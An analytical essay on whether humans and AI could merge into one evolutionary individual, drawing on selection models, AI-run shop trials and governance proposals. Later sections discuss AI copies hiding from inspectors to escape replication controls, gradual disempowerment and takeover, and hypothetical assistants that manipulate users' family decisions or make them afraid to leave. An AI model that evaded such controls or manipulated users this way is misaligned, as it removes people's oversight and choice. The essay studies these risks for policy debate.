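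Suppose that in a normal generation, a self-directed copy leaves 2 copies and a helpful one leaves 1.6. In one generation out of ten, a failure occurs instead. People restore every helpful copy, but only a tenth of the self-directed ones recover. Over ten generations, a lineage of self-directed copies grows 51-fold and a lineage of helpful copies grows 69-fold. A lineage in which 40% of the copies are helpful in each generation grows the most, 111-fold.

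If half of the self-directed copies could recover without people, an entirely self-directed lineage would grow 256-fold, and any helping would slow its growth. Selection therefore favours helping only while AI depends on people for something that matters to its reproduction. Helping could also lose its advantage as the number of copies grows, because people might no longer be able to restore them all.

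People also have to be able to tell which copies helped. Lo and Zhao derive a condition for rewards that resembles Hamilton's rule, with accuracy in place of relatedness. Suppose a system that helps makes 0.4 fewer copies of itself on average, and people give one extra copy to each system they judge helpful. If they reward 80% of helpful systems and 30% of the others, helping gains a system an average of 0.5 copies, more than it loses, so selection favors helping. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the gain is only 0.2 copies and selection works against helping.

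Judging AI systems takes effort, but everyone benefits from helpful AI whether or not they judge. In the model, selection can therefore favour people who leave the judging to others, until too few judges remain to keep AI helpful. By contrast, biological hosts that use sanctions usually gain directly, since a legume that feeds productive bacteria gets the nitrogen itself.

Even if sanctions worked perfectly, they would produce cooperation between two populations, but not necessarily a composite that reproduces. West and colleagues doubted that sanctions could complete a transition even between living species. In Lo and Zhao's model, people as a group reward AI lineages, and no family is tied to a particular lineage. The two populations can still partly share a fate, though they have no joint offspring. If AI can't recover from failures without people, a decline in the human population also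 makes AI more vulnerable, and under the model's assumptions AI then can't drive people to extinction.

A closer link would require an AI lineage to spread mainly from parents to children. Suppose each person has one copy and every child receives one, with no other copying. A couple with three children turns two copies into three, so the lineage grows by half in a 25-year generation. A rival lineage that could also spread to strangers and grew by 10% a year would multiply almost elevenfold in the same time. Selection would then favour whatever helped AI move between families, even if it left those families with fewer children.

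Mitochondria can no longer reproduce on their own because they can't live outside the cell. AI lineages would also have to lose this ability to form one evolutionary individual with humans, although easy copying and the exchange of parts are among the main reasons to expect them to evolve quickly. The faster an AI lineage can spread by itself, the less its success depends on any particular family having children.

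## Companies of people and AI that copy themselves

Companies are faster hosts for software than families, because a company can open a second site within months, while a human generation takes about 25 years. Schönfeldt proposes that companies in which people and AI agents work together like colleagues could begin to reproduce, and that this could start a transition in individuality even if nobody intended it. He calls such a company a Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisation (RACIO).

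Companies already vary and compete, but most have no offspring. Schönfeldt attributes this to cost, since a parent company would have to train new people and transfer its whole structure to them. AI agents could remove much of that cost by learning how a business works and then copying themselves. Rainey discusses the idea in one paragraph of *Autogenic transitions in individuality* and thanks Schönfeldt for it. If a portable AI system held a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and decision rules, someone could copy it to a new place, where it would recruit people and the new firm would resemble its parent. Neither offers data, and Schönfeldt calls his results preliminary.

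### An invented firm and its descendants

A bicycle repair shop in Leeds might employ six mechanics and use AI agents to order parts, set prices, book repairs, interview applicants and train new staff. After three years, the agents' records would show which faults tend to come back, which suppliers deliver late and which interview questions pick out good mechanics.

The owner then opens a shop in York. She copies the agents and their records, rents premises and lets the agents hire six local people. The mechanics and customers stay in Leeds. Anything the mechanics know but never told the agents also stays behind, and in a skilled trade that could be a lot.

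The two shops soon begin to differ. The York agents might learn to phone customers before any expensive repair. If the owner later copies the York shop's records into a new shop in Hull, the Hull agents inherit the habit, while agents in shops copied from Leeds do not. A descendant is a shop whose agents began as a copy of one particular shop's agents. If the owner instead ran every shop from one central system and updated them all at once, her chain would grow, but no shop would have descendants.

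Fast reproduction would also leave less time for new learning to replace what a shop inherited. That replacement was a problem for Rainey's personal devices. Even if a shop lost 10% of its inherited contents each year, it would still have 81% of them to pass on when it founded another shop after two years.

Rainey expects competition to favour the firms that most reliably produce descendants like themselves, and these need not be the most profitable. Suppose that no shop ever closes, that each shop using the Leeds method founds one new shop every two years, and that 95% of the new shops keep the method. The number of shops using it then grows 1.95-fold every two years and 28-fold in ten. A rival method earns enough to found three shops for every two that the Leeds method founds, but it relies on a knack that is hard to record, so only 60% of new shops keep it. Although it earns more per shop,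 the rival method grows only 1.9-fold every two years and 25-fold in ten.

### Staff who follow the routine

Rainey thinks such firms would probably choose, train and keep people based on how far they complied with the AI's routines and decisions. In the example, a York mechanic who ignores the agents makes the York shop less like the one in Leeds. If the Leeds method is good, the York shop then earns less and founds fewer shops. Interview questions that happen to select people who follow instructions would spread, even though no owner had tried to hire obedient staff.

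How far this would go depends on where a firm's improvements come from. Schönfeldt's agents learn from the people they work with, and would learn little from mechanics who only did as they were told. If a mechanic finds a quicker way to straighten a wheel and the agents record it, every later shop could improve, though the firm would then need that mechanic less. Compliance should therefore be most useful in work that is already routine and least useful where conditions keep changing.

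### Franchises and spin-offs

Companies had something like offspring long before AI. In a franchise, such as a fast-food chain, a parent company licenses its brand and operating manual to the owners of separate outlets, which can be very alike. But an outlet that finds a better way of working does not normally license outlets of its own, so there is usually only one generation of offspring.

Spin-offs, which are firms started by former employees of another firm in the same industry, can form family trees with more generations. People who left Shockley Semiconductor founded Fairchild, and people who left Fairchild founded Intel. The founders bring their old employer's habits with them from memory, so a spin-off resembles its parent firm less closely.

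*Falling Not Far from the Tree* used survey and register data to measure how far start-ups inherit working practices from their founders' former employers, or "parents". About 70% of pairings between start-ups and other established organisations were less alike than the average start-up and its parent, compared with the roughly 50% expected if parentage made no difference. The estimated extra overlap in practices between a start-up and its parent was almost 10%. Firms do inherit practices, but most differences between firms do not seem to come from their parents.

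Success seems to run in families of firms too. *Parental endowments versus business acumen* cites many studies in which spin-offs benefited from what their founders had learned at the parent firm, and better firms had better spin-offs. It contrasts these with a case from a low-tech service industry that turned out dismally. The usual pattern is also weaker evidence of inheritance than it seems, because good firms may attract able people who would have done well wherever they had worked before. According to Walter, Heinrichs and Walter, some founders only exploit the knowledge they absorbed from the parent firm, while others develop it further.

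Schönfeldt's companies would copy themselves as closely as franchises do and form long lines of descent, as spin-offs do. No existing kind of firm does both to any great degree.

### Businesses run by AI agents in 2026

Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, has run some of the best-documented trials. It began with a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office and moved on to a shop and a café within a year (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

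The company signed a three-year lease for the shop, Andon Market in San Francisco. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to make a profit, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. By September only $60,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to a newspaper report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

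The Stockholm café opened in mid-April, run by an agent called Mona. Nova News reported in *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* that it drew 50 to 80 curious customers a day at first. Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many of those days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

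Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, bought three small digital businesses and put a network of agents called Steve-001 in charge of them. Stanciuc (2026) gives the company's own early figures in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*. One business had raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another was 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. At one business, two agents kept handing the same website update back and forth because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access to make it. Steve-001 then changed its own rules and added a coordinating agent to settle such cases, an improvement that a copied firm could inherit.

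None of these businesses appears to have founded another. The café is not a copy of the shop, since both were running by April and they use different models. The café's Mona uses Google's Gemini, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), and the shop's Luna uses Anthropic's Claude. Andon Labs' founders said in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that they were not trying to build a worldwide chain. Skyfall's three businesses existed before it bought them, so they are more like three hosts that acquired the same symbiont than a parent with two daughters.

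Copying may get easier, because companies have started to sell tools for setting up such businesses. In September Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform it uses for its own trials, which lets people hand a business over to AI agents. Y Combinator's start-up listing *NanoCorp* advertises an autonomous company from a single prompt. But businesses started from the same product are not descended from one another, just as two new phones are not. A business would have a descendant when somebody used its records to start a second one.

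The trials so far provide little evidence on Rainey's prediction that firms would keep the staff who comply. Luna wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it and gave warnings and extra training for months to a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. One of the shop's clerks sometimes ignores Luna's requests because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. At the café, a barista complained that Mona messaged him at night, forgot his holiday requests and asked him to pay for purchases himself. Both AI managers were too forgetful to select staff consistently for any trait. Andon Labs also employs the San Francisco shop's staff directly, on guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

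### What the new firm would inherit

A population of shops like the invented one could pass the first two of the five tests, because the shops would differ from one another and each would start from a particular parent's records. Human societies would do less well, since they persist and grow but seldom have offspring. Neither test requires genes, so cultural reproduction is enough.

The proposal fails the third test, the loss of independent reproduction, because employees have children whether or not their firm opens another shop, and they can leave. Schönfeldt argues that a firm with a competitive advantage increases the evolutionary fitness of the individuals inside it. This would be literally true for the AI agents, because every new shop contains copies of them. A mechanic might get better pay or a safer job from the firm's success, but neither necessarily leads to more children.

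Conflict would be only partly suppressed. AI agents that could spread only when their shop founded another would gain nothing by harming it, but people could still gain. A mechanic who leaves and opens a rival shop with the same methods has reproduced those methods at the parent's expense, so an ordinary spin-off is also a failure of conflict suppression. Contracts that forbid former staff to compete are a kind of policing. Skyfall's coordinating agent is probably a trait that serves the whole business, but it came from a change within one network of agents, not from selection among many firms.

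A deeper problem with calling such a firm a union of people and AI is that only the AI side has a line of descent that matches the firm's. The York shop gets its agents from Leeds and its mechanics from the local labour market, much as some animals inherit their genes but pick up their gut bacteria from their surroundings. The firms would really reproduce, and market competition could shape them, but calling the result a human–AI individual stretches the word, because each new firm would have to find its people just as it has to find premises.

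Other organisations might come closer. Schönfeldt mentions political and faith-based ones, though he doesn't work out the cases. Suppose that a religious community ran its affairs through AI agents, that members' children usually joined, and that when it grew too large, some families left with a copy of the agents to found a daughter community. People and AI would then descend together, but the community would also fail the third test, because members could still have children outside it.

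### Owners as breeders

In the bicycle example, the owner decides which shop to copy, which is breeding in Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's sense. But owners also compete. One who keeps copying a shop that loses money will eventually run out of funds, and nobody chooses which owners stay in business. So the process would be breeding inside each company and something closer to unplanned selection across the market.

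Bred firms can still form a Darwinian population, as the red–green communities did, but they depend on a scaffold. Andon Labs supplied the lease, the starting money and the legal employer for Luna's shop, and at Skyfall a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. For endogenisation, the agents would have to keep enough of the profits to found new firms and decide for themselves when to do it. Schönfeldt says an organisation cannot replicate unless it acquires enough resources. Andon Market used up $40,000 in about five months, so it could not have paid for a second shop out of its earnings.

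## Who would control a merged human–AI individual

If companies of people and AI, like the invented bicycle shops, became true evolutionary individuals, the people inside them might have little control. Rainey argues this towards the end of *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. In every known transition, he writes, the parts gradually lost autonomy. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Selection on the composite is indifferent to where its parts came from.
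2. The part best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information can take control, and this need not be the biological part.
3. People would therefore get no protection from having made AI.
4. They could end up like mitochondria, "essential but subordinate".

The argument applies only to a composite that already reproduces and undergoes selection as a whole. The claim about origins is sound for such a composite, because the fact that one part invented the other doesn't by itself help the whole leave more offspring. Origins can still matter indirectly by affecting what each part can do. For example, if developers build an AI system that can't copy itself without a person's approval, the composite starts out with that limit. Selection could remove the limit later, but only if variants without it arose and left more offspring.

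### Cells, farms and beehives

Rainey's main evidence about control is the complex cell, where the nucleus controls the mitochondria. He traces the nucleus to the archaeon. The captured microbes in plants and *Paulinella* also lost genes, so the complex cell isn't quite the only precedent. But in all three cases the subordinate partner lived inside the other, so the pattern may show what happens to a captive microbe rather than to whichever partner is worse at coordination.

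We also can't tell from the origin of the eukaryotic cell whether the partner that starts a transition tends to lose control, because nobody knows whether the archaeon captured the bacterium or the bacterium invaded the archaeon.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) names domestication alongside mitochondria as a lasting relationship between very unequal partners. In domestication, one partner gains much influence over the other's reproduction and care. Farmers shaped modern cattle and still decide which ones breed, so a species can remain in control of something it has largely made. Unlike cattle, however, AI might be better than farmers at coordinating a farm.

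Insect colonies suggest that a composite may have no single part in command. A honeybee queen lays most of the eggs, but her workers police one another. In an animal's body, the brain coordinates behaviour but leaves no descendants. Likewise, AI in a composite could handle most of the information while people kept making the decisions about having children. These examples are consistent with Rainey's claim, which is only that control need not go to the biological part. They count against the stronger idea that people in a composite would inevitably become like mitochondria.

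"Subordinate" can also mean several things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three forms of disempowerment that Bales distinguished in 2024. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want, and in disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. A person could avoid all three without controlling any AI directly. An airline passenger can't fly the plane but still chooses the destination, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that humanity might similarly keep control of what it cares about. But the passenger's choice depends on the airline needing customers and on other ways to travel being available.

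### What being needed is worth

Being essential to a merged individual might not protect people. A cell needs mitochondria, but it has hundreds or thousands of them and can digest a damaged one without much loss. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* eventually lost their mitochondria altogether, which would be a worse precedent for people than the one Rainey chose.

Mohseni uses a bargaining model to work out when being needed would keep people at least as well off as they were before AI. In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. AI makes people more productive, so they can live as well as before on a smaller share. If their share falls below some minimum, human labour and institutions fail, and AI produces less. When AI gives no weight to human welfare, a division that benefits both sides exists only if

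θ < 1 − m

Here θ is the fraction of its full productivity that AI would keep without people, and m is the share people need to keep working or to be as well off as before, whichever is larger.

If people need 10% of the resources to keep working and 25% to live as well as they did before AI, a deal can benefit both sides as long as θ is below 75%. If θ is 50%, AI gains from any deal that gives people at least 10% but less than 50%, so a deal that gives people 30% would benefit both sides.

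Bargaining might not lead to that deal. If a breakdown would cost people half of the welfare they had before AI, they would do slightly better to accept 10%, which would leave them with about 52% of that welfare by Mohseni's formula. Both sides would have agreed peacefully, but people would be worse off than if AI had never existed. If θ rose to 80%, AI would accept no deal that restored people's earlier welfare.

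People might also have leverage because they could do damage. In this example, if AI needed nothing from them, they would have to be able to destroy more than 25% of its potential output. The same amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of that output as AI grows more capable.

Mohseni assumes that AI will come to need people less, but acknowledges that new tasks for them might keep appearing. The model also treats people and AI as separate parties, each partly able to carry on alone. It therefore fits a partnership on its way to a transition better than a finished composite, whose parts could no longer reproduce separately. The model implies that people can bargain for good terms only while AI still needs them or they could still harm it.

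### Seeing it coming

Unlike the microbes that formed the complex cell, people can foresee what would happen to their descendants, and they can pass laws, organise and refuse. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, Rainey and Hochberg think the outcome will depend less on technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship between humans and AI.

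But people who foresee a bad outcome may still be unable to act together to prevent it. For example, the directors of two rival insurers might both prefer to keep people in charge of decisions. If one insurer hands its decisions to AI and cuts its prices, the other may have to follow or close.

*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) describes how control could pass to AI without a seizure of power. Companies protect their AI systems, improve them and acquire resources for them because this serves the companies' own aims. As the systems improve, the companies delegate more of this work to them, and the systems may eventually make most of the decisions about their own development. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review what Claude writes, but the company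 is delegating a growing share of the work even though it has warned that AI able to design its own successor could arrive before most institutions are prepared for it.

### Good for whom?

Hochberg takes a more favourable view of a merger. He says it would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening" from an evolutionary perspective, because many great transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms.

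This is a fair description of the transitions that biologists know about. But a failed union of microbes would probably have left no trace, so biologists know mainly about unions that lasted, and mergers may usually be less stable than the record suggests. Stability and complexity are also properties of the whole, and a whole can improve by destroying some of its parts. As a human hand develops, for example, the cells between the fingers die, which makes the hand more useful. Those cells don't suffer, but people would if a society or a company improved itself in a similar way.

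Reproductive success does not guarantee a good life. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, far more than there ever were of their wild ancestors, and many live in crowded sheds until they are slaughtered at a few weeks old. Evolution can therefore favour an arrangement that makes the individuals in it worse off, as it did with early farming.

The composite's own success would not in itself make up for harm to the people in it. By Shi's distinction, a composite might have no mind of its own, in which case nothing could be good or bad for it in the way things are for a person. Its success would then matter only through its effects on the people in it, and on the AI if AI has welfare. If the composite did have a mind, its welfare might count as well, but that would not cancel out harm to the people.

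Hochberg is right that losing autonomy is not always harmful. Drivers gave up the freedom to choose a side of the road, and almost everyone benefited. But judging a merger would require knowing what life was like for the people in it, and the history of cells provides no evidence about that.

Estep goes further than Hochberg and recommends merging with AI as protection against both extinction and irrelevance. He argues that if AI surpasses people at everything that fulfils them, those who remain separate will have little left to do. His idea of a merger is very different from Rainey's. He regards today's language models as an early stage of it, because developers build them from human writing, and he imagines hybrids that need not look human or be mainly biological. Such a hybrid might preserve someone's values and ways of thinking, but it isn't obvious that the person would have survived.

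Estep also suggests that it may be wise to help the major AI systems merge into one coordinated global system, which would end competition among them. A single worldwide composite would have no rivals, so natural selection could not push it towards using people as cells use mitochondria. But people unhappy with it would have no other composite to join.

### Aligned with the composite

People usually call an AI system aligned if it does what they want or serves their interests. Selection on composites would instead favour AI that helps the composite persist and reproduce. The two need not always coincide, though they often do, since healthy people tend to live longer and can have more children.

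Suppose that children inherit their parents' assistants and that every couple would like two children. One line of assistants respects this wish, while another persuades its users to have three. If the two lines begin with equal numbers of users and nobody switches, the persuasive line will have 88% of all users after five generations. Most people would then have an assistant that had overridden one of the most important decisions of their lives, even if it were honest and helpful in every other respect.

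Conflict suppression raises a similar problem. Some parts of a human–AI composite are people, so suppressing conflict could mean controlling them. If a daughter replaces her family's AI assistant, that combination of people and AI ends with her mother. An assistant that made her afraid to switch, or steered her away from friends who used a different one, would help preserve the combination. Assistants whose users stayed would become more common, even if the assistants did not intend to keep them.

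Selection could change the people too. If those who readily followed an assistant's advice had more children, or were the ones who kept their jobs, nearly all users in later generations might say in a survey that they were satisfied. This could be because people had come to suit the AI, rather than because it served them well.

In Mohseni's model, alignment is the weight an AI gives to human welfare compared with its own goal. If more resources always help an AI pursue its goal, the weight needed to keep people as well off as before approaches 100% as the AI grows more capable. If AI variants that keep more resources also spread faster, alignment lasts only while something reliably penalises the misaligned ones. Developers can penalise a variant by retiring it, and customers can do so by leaving it. A merged individual that suppressed dissent among its human members would therefore weaken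 one of the safeguards that keep AI aligned with them.

### Losing influence without merging

Jan Kulveit and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2025, which they call gradual disempowerment, without appealing to evolutionary individuality. In Mohseni's summary, they argue that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and that automation removes this reason. For instance, a government funded mainly by income tax has a strong motive to keep its people healthy and educated. That motive would be weaker if most of its revenue came from a few AI companies. People could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (Kulveit and colleagues, quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*).

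In this account, disempowerment doesn't require anything to reproduce. A single permanent bureaucracy could sideline its citizens even if no composite ever passed any of the five tests. Kulveit and colleagues also expect institutions to stop needing people, whereas a cell still needs its subordinate mitochondria. If Mohseni is right about leverage, that would leave people in a weaker position than Rainey's comparison implies.

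*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that before people have to compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. More efficient teams could take over even if their work reflects human values less well, in which case important work would gradually drift away from what people value. This resembles selection on composites, except that the teams only have to win business, not leave offspring.

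Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe people as onlookers. Their account includes feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that slows it. But people who expect a change react to it before it arrives. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI use. Jedlička expects similar conflicts over AI, with different results in the United States, the European Union and China, which makes a uniform worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely.

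The objection is a convincing criticism of any forecast in which nobody resists, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. A strike puts pressure on an employer because the employer needs the workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might manage difficult problems better and even increase people's effective control. The essay also suggests that people could deal with problems as they emerge. It guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This reply is reasonable if "aligned" means aligned with the people affected.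 But an AI that faithfully served a ministry, a company or a composite could be aligned with it and still leave those people without influence.

### Controlling how AI reproduces

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend restricting AI replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the most important measure is to keep AI reproduction under central human control that is "absolute and complete". They insist on this because imperfect control selects for ways to escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

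Suppose one unauthorised copy in a thousand can hide from inspectors. Each round, the inspectors delete 90% of the copies that can't hide but only 10% of those that can, and the survivors then multiply at equal rates. Copies that can hide make up 42% of the total after three rounds and 87% after four. Imperfect control may still be worthwhile, because it leaves fewer copies in which a new way of hiding could arise. But inspectors would have to keep changing their methods.

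Control over copying could keep a merged human–AI individual from meeting the second test of individuality, reproduction with resemblance. If an authority must approve every copy of an AI system, it can stop a family or firm from passing on a copy of its own AI. But the same control would meet half of the third test by ending AI's ability to reproduce independently. An authority that allowed copying only from parent to child would create the arrangement that Rainey proposed in 2023. To prevent a transition, the authority would have to issue permits that kept the descent of AI systems separate from that of families and firms.

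### Measuring evolvability

Rana and Singh want regulators to ask of any AI deployment, "Can this system become a lineage?" Their proposed assessment covers five properties:

- whether the system can replicate or start new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether it can vary, for instance by rewriting itself or merging with other models
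- whether anything selects among the variants, such as benchmark scores, sales or success at evading control
- whether it has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computing, robots or institutions

Developers of high-impact agents would also record which prompts, memories and model parameters each version came from. An agent would have to pass shutdown tests before release, and it could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Rana and Singh call these conditions thresholds, but most are simple prohibitions or requirements. That makes them easier to enforce than a numerical score, but they don't specify how much variation or inheritance is too much.

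The assessment corresponds to the first two tests, variation and reproduction with resemblance, applied to AI alone, so it could miss a composite. The agents in the bicycle shops keep their records, vary between shops, face competition and deal with suppliers. They have every property but the first, self-replication, because the owner copies them. A regulator looking for AI that replicates by itself might therefore approve them, even as the firms formed long lines of descent. The records of descent would be more useful, because regulators could compare them with users' family trees or firms' histories to see whether particular people and particular AI systems were starting to descend together.

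### Being able to leave

People can also protect themselves by keeping the ability to switch systems or do without AI. These two abilities block different tests.

Switching weakens the second test, because Rainey's 2023 proposal works only if children keep a descendant of their parents' AI. If 30% of each generation switched to an unrelated system, only about 17% of family lines would still have their original AI lineage after five generations. Switching also lets users penalise a system that treats them badly. But it can favour flattery or addictive design as easily as good service, and everyone may still depend on some AI system.

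As long as people can have and raise children without AI, they have not lost independent reproduction, so the third test is not met. A legal right to leave is not enough to preserve this ability, because nobody could use that right once the necessary skills had died out. Someone has to keep practising and teaching those skills, even when AI does the same work more cheaply.

Members' ability to leave also makes conflict within the composite harder to suppress. A member who can leave with a family's savings or a firm's methods can gain at the expense of those who stay. The ability to leave therefore weakens the composite as an evolutionary individual, but it may be the main source of bargaining power for the people inside it.

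Tools for moving personal data between assistants make it easier for users to switch companies. They could also make it easier for parents to pass an assistant's memory to their children, which is the kind of copying that Rainey's proposal requires. A rule could let users move their data freely but require a child's assistant to start without a parent's memory unless the child later asked for it. This would keep switching easy while limiting how much memory passes from parent to child.

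### Who holds the controls

Central control of copying and freedom to leave are hard to combine. People can switch only if there are different systems to choose from, and an authority with complete control over copying could allow only one. As Rainey warned about inherited devices, a government that can compel copying can probably alter what is copied. Boudry says in Quillette that the danger of evolving AI depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. An authority might prevent AI from evolving selfish behaviour but then breed it to make citizens obedient.

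Rana and Singh propose that every agent variant be signed and revocable. A signature would let inspectors trace a harmful change to whoever made it, and revocation would let them stop the agent quickly. But a government with the same power could switch off the assistants of journalists or an opposition party shortly before an election.

One way to reduce this danger is to separate permission to copy a system from power over its contents. One body could license copies without being able to edit them, another could inspect the records of descent, and a court could review any decision to revoke an agent. This would not provide the absolute central control that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want, and it would probably be slower to stop an AI system that had begun to copy itself.
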